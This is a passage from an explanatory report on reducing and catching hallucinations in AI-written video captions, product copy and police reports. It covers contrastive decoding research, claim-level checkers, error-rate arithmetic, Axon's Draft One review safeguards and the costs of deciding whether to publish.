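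*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (October 2026) describes ARP-CD, a method that needs no training. It relies on attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. ARP-CD makes small changes to the video tokens to reduce the total attention they receive just before the answer begins. It then uses the changed tokens as the degraded copy for the whole answer.

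The table compares it with ordinary decoding and MotionCD. Higher scores are better.

| Model | VideoHallucer: ordinary | MotionCD | ARP-CD | EventHallusion: ordinary | MotionCD | ARP-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 46.5 | 36.4 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.0 | 44.4 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 27.9 | 24.1 | 32.0 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 35.2 |
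| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 26.4 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 52.2 |

MotionCD lowered every model's VideoHallucer score, so a correction designed for one kind of error can cause others. ARP-CD did better, though its gains on VideoHallucer were small and one model got slightly worse. Random changes of the same size raised the 3B model's EventHallusion score only to 41.4, which suggests that using attention to guide the changes helps.

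Increasing attention to the video did not work on its own. Two of the models scored lower on VideoHallucer when they generated answers directly from tokens modified this way than when they used ordinary decoding. The extra attention may go to irrelevant parts of the picture.

ARP-CD took about 3.8 to 6.3 times as long as ordinary decoding. It also needs the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide.

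### Where the gains come from

Much of the evidence for contrastive decoding comes from yes/no questions. One such test, POPE, asks whether an object is in a picture, and "yes" is the right answer half the time. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the improvements on POPE have little to do with hallucination.

LLaVA-1.5 mostly answers "no" when asked whether an object is in a degraded picture, so contrastive decoding with a noisy picture pushes its answers towards "yes" whether or not the object is there. On one set of pictures, where the model answered "yes" only 39% of the time, the method raised this to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the method raised the rate from 54% to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced similar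 gains.

The plausibility rule also accounts for gains over random sampling from the model's probabilities, which many studies compare with contrastive decoding. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives the wrong answer "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, so sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. A plausibility rule that removes words with less than a tenth of the top probability excludes "yes" and makes the answer always right, without any contrast. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, does the same without extra computation.

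Tests on free-form captions mostly support the criticism. Several use CHAIR, which compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those that people have labelled in the picture (*CONCOR*, 2026). *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined three contrastive methods and traced most of their gains on captions to the plausibility rule, which made sampling more like greedy decoding. The contrast itself raised the scores of absent objects as often as it lowered them. Replacing it with random noise of similar size gave equal or better results.

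*BTS* (2026) found that none of the contrastive methods it tested on captions reduced hallucination. Correcting every word shortened the captions from about 84 words to 70 but increased the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the picture. This is a particularly poor result because shorter captions usually score better on such tests.

By contrast, *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20% improvement in CHAIR scores. Its method combines several degraded versions, including one with key words removed from the text. Bendre and colleagues didn't test this method, so more elaborate contrasts may still work where simple ones fail.

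These caption tests all use still images, and the criticism applies only in part to the two video methods. Xing and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the plausibility rule can't explain their gains. A shift towards "yes" might explain some of them, since Qwen3-VL 8B answered questions about several factors in real footage correctly 49% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 76% when it was "no". But such a shift wouldn't improve multiple-choice answers, which also got better.

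ARP-CD made modest gains on VideoHallucer, where paired questions limit how much a model can gain by answering "yes" more often. It made larger gains on EventHallusion, but that benchmark's combined score doesn't show how much the descriptions improved.

A team should therefore try greedy decoding first. In the example of the two shoes, it reduced the share of wrong brands from 48% to 40%. A contrastive method is worth the extra computation only if it beats greedy decoding when people check the team's own texts and count both the false claims and the true claims left out.

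Long texts are harder for any method that works word by word. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) cites evidence that models rely more on the preceding text and less on the picture as they write. Anand and colleagues warn that earlier decoding methods become less effective towards the end of a text, where hallucinations are most likely. A checker that works on the finished draft can examine the last sentence as closely as the first.

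### Checking the draft claim by claim

The flawed sweatpants copy from earlier, with its Nike brand, German origin, zip, jogging and breathable, quick-drying fabric, shows the steps.

First, software or a language model splits the copy into claims that make sense alone. For example, "The model jogs in them" becomes "the man in the clip jogs", because a checker given only the original sentence can't identify "the model". The software then checks the brand, material, country and intended buyer against the record, and the stripes, zip and jogging against the video. Programs like those described earlier can test claims that need arithmetic.

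The record supplies the right brand, so the software can correct that claim. It deletes the other five that fail:

> These Adidas sweatpants are pure cotton and right for spring. They are comfy and cut for young men, with three stripes down each leg.

The five remaining factual claims are all supported. The software could have changed "jogs" to "turns", but that would hardly help to sell trousers.

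*FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025) automates the checking of claims in video descriptions. A language model extracts the factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each into a yes/no question, which a video model answers. FIFA also addresses two problems caused by splitting a description into separate claims.

A sentence can be false even when each claim in it is true on its own. Suppose one person in a video wears red clothes and another wears a blue hat, but the description gives both to the same person. "Someone wears red clothes" and "someone wears a blue hat" are both true, so checking them separately misses the error. FIFA therefore also checks larger claims that keep the details of an event together.

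Some claims depend on others. If there is no dog, "the dog is white" can't be right, even if the video model outputs "yes". FIFA records these dependencies and rejects any claim that depends on a rejected one.

People found that the extracted questions matched the facts in video descriptions about 95% of the time, and that 99% of the dependencies were valid. The best of six video models, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, answered only 80.1% of 714 questions correctly. Most of the risk therefore comes from comparing claims with the video rather than from splitting the text.

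For the correction step, a language model receives the draft with the questions and answers, then rewrites it. Jing and colleagues tested this on captions of 100 short videos:

| Model that wrote the caption | COAHA (lower is better) | FIFA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 52.5 → 47.2 | 63.4 → 66.1 |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.3 → 45.9 | 60.5 → 65.5 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | 37.7 → 25.9 | 64.5 → 69.8 |
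| Video-LLaMA3 | 63.3 → 51.3 | 65.3 → 70.4 |

The FIFA score and COAHA, an older measure of hallucination that uses reference captions, both improved for every model, but neither is strong evidence that the correction works. COAHA agreed only weakly with human ratings in the same study. Like the correction, the FIFA score depends on a video model's answers, so it will tend to reward changes based on the checker's mistakes. Even so, the FIFA score stayed near 70. It should have come close to 100 if the rewriting had removed every rejected claim without adding new errors.

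Yes/no answers may be part of the problem. "Is the man jogging? No" shows that the claim is wrong but not what the man is doing, so the rewriting model has to guess or leave the action out. A yes/no question also has no good answer when the video hides the detail, as when the man's hands cover a pocket. A safer checker would allow "can't tell" as an answer, delete claims that receive it, and replace a claim only when the source provides the right value. It would then check the rewritten sentence.

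### Replacing values from the record at JD.com

Software can use a database record to correct a value without a language model. *Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes a later copywriting system at JD.com that extracts the values of common attributes from the copy using regular expressions, which are patterns for finding particular kinds of text. The system then compares each value with the one in JD.com's product database and replaces it if the two differ.

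For the sweatpants, a pattern for brands would find "Nike", and the software would replace it with "Adidas". This is quick, and the new value comes from the database instead of a model's guess. But the patterns cover only the attributes someone has included, so "dries in an hour" would probably be missed. A simple pattern could also wrongly change "softer than Nike's sweatpants" to "softer than Adidas's sweatpants". And if the copy later mentions the swoosh, correcting the brand leaves a text that contradicts itself.

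Guo and colleagues report that the system had produced 56,000 texts since October 2021. People screened the texts before customers saw them. Reviewers judged 96.3% of the best version's texts valid and informative enough to display. That figure covers the whole system and doesn't show how many wrong values the patterns caught.

### Marking the false words

Another approach is to have a model mark the false words, so that an editor or a program can change only those. Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, built a dataset of 1,167 videos with one-sentence captions, each containing at least one error. Annotators marked the false words, labelled them "invented" or "contradictory" (roughly the same as unsupported and contradicted), and made the smallest edit that would remove the error.

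Existing video models were poor at finding false tokens. VideoLLaMA3, for example, found only 1.6% of them. After Nakada and colleagues trained it on captions into which another model had inserted errors, it found 34.3%, the best result in the study, and 68.6% of the tokens it marked were false. In a caption collection with 100 false tokens, the trained model would mark about 50 tokens, 34 of them false. Deleting all the marked tokens would remove about 16 correct ones and leave about two-thirds of the errors in place.

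Even these results overstate how well the model would perform in normal use, because every caption in the test contained an error. In normal use, the model would also process correct captions and could wrongly mark words in them.

Training on real errors seems to require fewer examples than training on inserted ones. VideoLLaMA3 did about as well when trained on 500 hand-marked captions as it did when trained on 5,000 captions with inserted errors.

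Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, compared real and inserted errors in image captions that averaged more than 200 words. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions, and people marked its mistakes. For the other half of the test, a model inserted errors into corrected captions. The table shows the share of false tokens that each model found:

| Checker | Inserted errors | Real errors |
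|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 70% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 9% |

Models had to copy out the whole caption while marking its errors, so a checker that handles one claim at a time may do better. Contrastive decoding lowered the F1 score of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, from 0.39 to 0.12 on inserted errors.

The models still ranked in much the same order on inserted errors as on real ones. Inserted errors are therefore useful for choosing between checkers, but results on them greatly overstate how many of a writer's own mistakes a checker will find.

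### What a checker leaves behind

Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, of which 15 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It therefore flags

0.80 × 15 = 12 false claims

0.05 × 85 = 4.25 true claims

If the software deletes everything flagged, 3 false and 80.75 true claims remain, and the new error rate is

3 / (3 + 80.75) ≈ 3.6%

The remaining error rate is about a quarter of the original, but about four true claims are lost. The rate may still be too high for publication. If errors were independent, 31% of advertisements with ten remaining claims would contain at least one error.

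The table compares this checker with some alternatives:

| Checker | False claims left | Total claims left | Error rate | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 100 | 15% | 0 |
| Catches 80%, rejects 5% of true claims | 3 | 84 | 3.6% | 4 |
| 80% accurate on true and false claims alike | 3 | 71 | 4.2% | 17 |
| As in the second row, but shares the writer's blind spots | 9 | 90 | 10% | 4 |
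| Two independent checkers like the second row | 0.6 | 77 | 0.8% | 8 |

A single accuracy figure, such as the 80% for FIFA's best video model, isn't enough to judge a checker, as the third row shows. A checker with 80% accuracy on both true and false claims would remove as many errors as the one in the second row but delete four times as many true claims.

Suppose a model rewrites the 16 or so flagged claims instead of deleting them, and 15% of the rewritten claims are false. The text keeps all 100 claims, but the rewriting adds about 2.4 errors to the 3 that the checker missed. The error rate is then about 5.4%, which is higher than after deletion.

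The fourth row shows the result if 10 of the 15 false claims come from weaknesses that the writer and the checker share. The checker then catches only 2 of those 10 and 4 of the other 5, which leaves 9 false claims.

A model can easily miss errors when it checks its own text. If it uses the same input for the check, it is likely to accept a claim that it found probable enough to write. A label that was illegible in the frames during writing will still be illegible during the check. Running such a checker twice mostly repeats its mistakes, so the result in the last row requires two checkers that fail on different claims.

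Since judge models can favour their own captions, as Gemini and Kimi did in the study by Khedia and colleagues, using a checker from another company may help. But in *DetailVerifyBench*, other companies' models also missed most of Gemini's real errors, which suggests that switching models isn't enough. Those models may share Gemini's weaknesses, or the errors may just be hard to see. A better safeguard is to give the checker different evidence, such as the seller's record, a sharper close-up of the waistband, or extra frames from the moment when the man supposedly jogs.

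The team also has to measure what share of the writing model's own mistakes the checker catches. With about 100 such mistakes, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. If 15% of claims are false, people need to label about 670 claims to find about 100 mistakes.

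## Human review before publication

Automatic checkers miss some errors, so a person usually decides whether to publish a text. That person needs the source video or data as well as the draft, because a sentence with a factual error can read just as well as the correct version. If a draft says "These Nike sweatpants are pure cotton" and the brand is wrong, careful reading alone won't reveal the error.

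### What a reviewer needs

Police reports show what review involves, because an officer must sign each report and may have to defend it in court. Draft One, a program from the body camera company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a draft report, which the officer then edits.

Reviewers need access to the source to check a draft against it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that the recording and its transcript appear beside the draft. But new user roles don't include permission to play recordings until an administrator adds it. An officer without that permission can generate a report from a transcript but can't check it against the audio.

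Each claim should also link to its evidence, such as a timestamp in the video or a field in the data. In the earlier symbolic-reference experiment, such links cut checking time by a fifth. Reviewers should check claims without links first, since nobody has yet found evidence for them.

The reviewer should start with the claims that would do the most harm if false. In a police report, these include who held a weapon, who agreed to a search and what a suspect admitted. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that the report is often the only official account of an incident and influences detention, charges and plea bargains. For product copy, the reviewer would start with safety warnings and age limits.

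Someone also has to keep the original draft, because without it nobody can tell how often the model was wrong or how much the reviewer corrected. In July 2025, the digital rights group EFF reported that text from Axon's Draft One disappeared once an officer had copied it and closed the window. An Axon manager had said this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". According to the California State Senate, a California law now requires police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. The law, *Penal Code section 13663*, also requires the report to name the AI program and carry the officer's signature. Axon has since added an option to keep first drafts, but it is off by default.

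Reviewers need a rule for when to reject a draft. Axon advises officers to discard one if fixing it would take longer than writing the report themselves. That rule saves officers time but doesn't ensure that the report is accurate. A draft with one error is more likely to contain others, and the reviewer won't find them all. A stricter rule might be to discard any draft with one false claim about a weapon, an injury or consent, or with three false claims of any kind.

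### The officer who turned into a frog

There are two versions of the best-known mistake in an AI-written police report. One comes from Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, Utah, who told the city council in late October 2025 about a report from the police department in West Jordan, Utah, where his son-in-law works. According to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), Sever recalled reading that an officer turned into a frog and that a magic book began granting wishes. A Harry Potter film had been playing in the background, and the software had added its sound to the report.

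FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* places the incident in Heber City instead. In that report, a sergeant named Keel says the film was *The Princess and the Frog*. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeated this version in January 2026, citing FOX 13.

The dates make West Jordan the more likely source of the frog report. Heber City's trial of AI report writing began about a week before November 10, when a sergeant there described it, so Sever told the story before his own officers had started using the software. Two separate frog errors are possible but unlikely. None of these accounts reproduces the police report, so even the better one depends on the chief's memory. FOX 13 doesn't make clear which program wrote the report. Heber City was testing both Draft One, which uses only sound, and Code Four, which uses sound and pictures.

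Whichever department it was, the software treated speech from a film as an event at the scene, much as the sweatpants caption included jogging because of what the presenter said. Any officer who reads the draft will delete a mention of a frog. If the same television had been showing a crime drama, the draft could have mentioned a gun instead, and an officer might well leave that in.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. It also describes a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which the input recorded only that an assault victim did not go to a medical facility, but the AI-written report said the victim had refused to go.

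### Planted errors

To discourage careless reading, Axon offers a setting that inserts absurd sentences into each draft, such as "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." The officer can't submit the report or copy the full draft until they remove these sentences. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that most agencies were saying no to the setting.

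A separate setting requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything. An officer whose draft is already accurate still has to alter it. EFF found that a software bug had let officers bypass these safeguards at least three times.

The Summit County Sheriff's Office, also in Utah, tried Draft One with six deputies for 90 days and kept the planted-error setting on. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told The Park Record that the errors forced deputies to read and correct each draft, which made the time savings less impressive. The office considered the setting essential, so it decided the software wasn't worth the money. Heber City had the setting off, and Sever said he hadn't known about it. In May 2026, Sever told KPCW that a report that used to take an hour now took about 10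 minutes (*Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing*).

These two departments suggest that much of the time saved comes from reading less carefully, though neither ran a controlled comparison. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, ran a randomized trial of Draft One at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire. In the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), he says Draft One saved no time, although about half of the officers believed it had. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* reports that officers there spent the time removing irrelevant material, fixing mistakes and adding facts the draft had missed. Manchester stopped using Draft One in 2024.

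Planting an absurd detail, such as a squirrel, in a draft police report tests the wrong skill, because an officer can find it by skimming, without playing the recording. In experiments at Carnegie Mellon, experienced officers corrected reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI-written text and knew that no real case depended on it, so they might do better at work.

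Believable planted errors would be a harder test, and would also help a department estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the software plants 20 in a batch of drafts. Officers remove 14 of them, or 70%, and also correct 35 real errors. If the planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, the drafts originally contained

35 / 0.70 = 50 real errors

and 15 remain. The software must keep a list of the planted errors and remove the other six before anyone files the reports. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they were for the checking models in *DetailVerifyBench*, the true number remaining is higher than 15.

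### What reading a false draft does to memory

An officer who reviews a draft is also a witness, and false details in a draft can change what a witness remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 432 people. Everyone read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, then took memory tests and rated the incident.

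The false details significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The experiment also tested two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body camera footage. The published abstract calls them "largely effective". *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), a conference abstract by the same researchers, calls the protection "partial". Both descriptions imply that some of the harm remained. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there may be harder to mislead.

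People who have seen footage of an event can still be misled by a false written account of it. CREST's *In the misinformation age, remember that your memories might be fake news* describes an earlier study in which participants watched footage of an officer hitting an unarmed civilian with a baton and also read the officer's report, which was full of mistakes. Their answers often matched the false report. Perhaps people need a reason to look for differences between the footage and the report, and the instruction to find errors gives them one.

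The simplest precaution is for officers to record their own account before they see the draft. Stanley suggests that they dictate it and let software transcribe and tidy the recording, which stays on file. Adams recommends starting from the officer's own notes or spoken words and then editing every sentence of the result, because people remember what they write better than what they review. A reviewer of product copy can likewise watch the clip and note its main features before reading the text.

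### What 92 senior officers could judge

Heber City's chief expects supervisors to catch any faulty report that an officer lets through. Adams and colleagues tested how well supervisors judge such reports. They recruited 92 officers, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for almost 22 years on average. The officers made 354 ratings of 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Draft One had drafted 20 of the 80.

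The officers did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but they approved about 22% of reports both with and without AI assistance.

The accuracy result is less certain than it may sound. Its p-value was 0.038, which means that a difference this large would appear about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. But the study tested six qualities. If the six tests were independent, the chance that at least one would give such a result by luck is

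1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶ ≈ 21%

All six estimates were worse for AI, which adds some support, but ratings of the same report for clarity and usefulness are far from independent. The combined score showed no reliable difference.

Without the footage, a supervisor can notice that a report contradicts itself, leaves a gap in the sequence of events or describes something implausible. But they would miss a knife that was never there if it fit the story, and they might mark a report down for describing a strange event that did happen. The ratings therefore measure how accurate a report seems. Adams and colleagues also found that the AI-assisted reports were harder to read, and their style may have affected the accuracy ratings.

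To count actual errors, someone has to compare a sample of finished reports with the recordings. The police department in Boulder, Colorado, tried this in monthly audits.

### The recap nobody seems to have checked

A reviewer would not have needed expertise to catch the errors in the *Fallout* recap that Amazon withdrew in December 2025. The recap moved scenes from 2077 to the 1950s and changed the relationship between two main characters. Gizmodo reports that the narration described Lucy and the Ghoul joining forces as a "die here or leave with me" ultimatum, when in the show they reach a silent understanding.

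The first mistake probably arose because the world of *Fallout* looks like 1950s America, down to the cars and furniture, and a model could easily infer the period from the images. The second is the kind of dramatic turn that recaps often contain. Anyone who had watched the season closely could have caught both. Either no such person compared the recap with the episodes, or they did and missed the mistakes.

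Amazon removed the recap without explaining what had gone wrong. Gizmodo asked Prime Video for comment two days in a row and had received no answer when it published its article. A month earlier, a Prime Video vice president had called the feature "a groundbreaking application of generative AI for streaming", as Advanced Television reported.

The production team already knew when each scene took place, who travelled with whom and why, and who died. With a list of 20 such facts, including the episode and time of each, one person could have checked the short recap in perhaps half an hour, which is very little time for a video meant to prepare viewers for a new season.

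### Who answers for a false product claim

A false product claim can have more serious consequences than a false recap because it can break the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, and it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. When it announced a group of cases about deceptive AI use in September 2024, it stressed that existing law contains no exemption for AI. In Britain, the Committee of Advertising Practice, which writes the advertising code, holds advertisers responsible for advertisements they produce with automated tools.

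In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The case concerned customer service rather than advertising, but a shop that blamed its copywriting model would have much the same difficulty avoiding liability.

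A contract can determine whether the seller or the AI company reimburses the shop, but it generally won't stop a regulator or customer from pursuing the business that published the claim. A reviewer's approval is also not a reasonable basis for the claim. If the sweatpants copy calls the fabric "breathable", the shop should have a test result on file before publishing the text, whoever wrote it.

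### Deciding whether to release the text

Deciding whether a text is fit to publish requires knowing how often each kind of error occurs and how serious it is. An overall error rate is not enough, because some errors are much more serious than others.

Suppose a shop wants to publish AI-written copy for thousands of products. After the automatic checker has processed the texts, people label a random sample of 300, each about a different product. All the costs below are invented, and each is the total for all customers the error affects.

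| Kind of error | Texts affected | Rate used | Cost per error | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wrong style name | 30 | 10% | $1 | $0.10 |
| Causes returns, such as a wrong material | 12 | 4% | $40 | $1.60 |
| Serious, such as a false safety claim | 0 | up to 1% | $5,000 | up to $50.00 |

The sample contained no serious errors, but by the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 1%. That possibility accounts for nearly all of the $51.70 total. The shop expects each text to earn $5 more than a plain list of attributes, so this evidence doesn't justify publishing them.

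A larger sample could help, but it would need about 4,500 texts. After the other errors, $3.30 of the $5 remains, which would cover serious errors in at most 0.066% of texts, or about one in 1,500. To show that the rate is that low, people would have to label all 4,500 texts without finding a serious error.

Controlling serious claims directly is cheaper. Suppose software deletes every claim about safety, age limits or waterproofing that is not on the product's approved list, and a separate test shows that this removes 98% of serious errors. A reviewer costs $30 an hour and catches 80% of the errors in the claims they check. Checking a whole text against its source takes six minutes, while checking only the serious claims takes one.

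| Release option | Checking cost | Allowance for errors | Total per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish as it is | $0 | $51.70 | $51.70 |
| Review everything | $3.00 | $10.34 | $13.34 |
| Filter serious claims | $0 | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| Filter, then review everything | $3.00 | $0.54 | $3.54 |
| Filter, then review costly claims | $0.50 | $0.62 | $1.12 |

The last option is the best. Reviewing everything after the filter costs $2.50 more per text and prevents only another 8 cents' worth of minor errors. The last option would still be best if the filter removed only 90% of serious errors. It would then cost $1.92, while the filter alone would cost $6.70 and lose money.

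The shop should apply the decision only to the kinds of product it sampled, and test again when the model, the prompt or the range of products changes. It should also decide in advance what would stop publication. One serious error in a published text might justify withdrawing all the copy in that category until someone finds the cause.

This calculation doesn't apply to police reports. The department saves officers' time, but most of the harm from a false report falls on the person it accuses, and time saved on other reports doesn't make up for a wrongful charge. A department can instead require officers to check every claim about weapons, injuries, consent and confessions against the recording, however low the average error rate is. It can also limit AI drafts to minor incidents. Draft One blocks reports on felonies and arrests by default, but Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying in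 2024 that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions".
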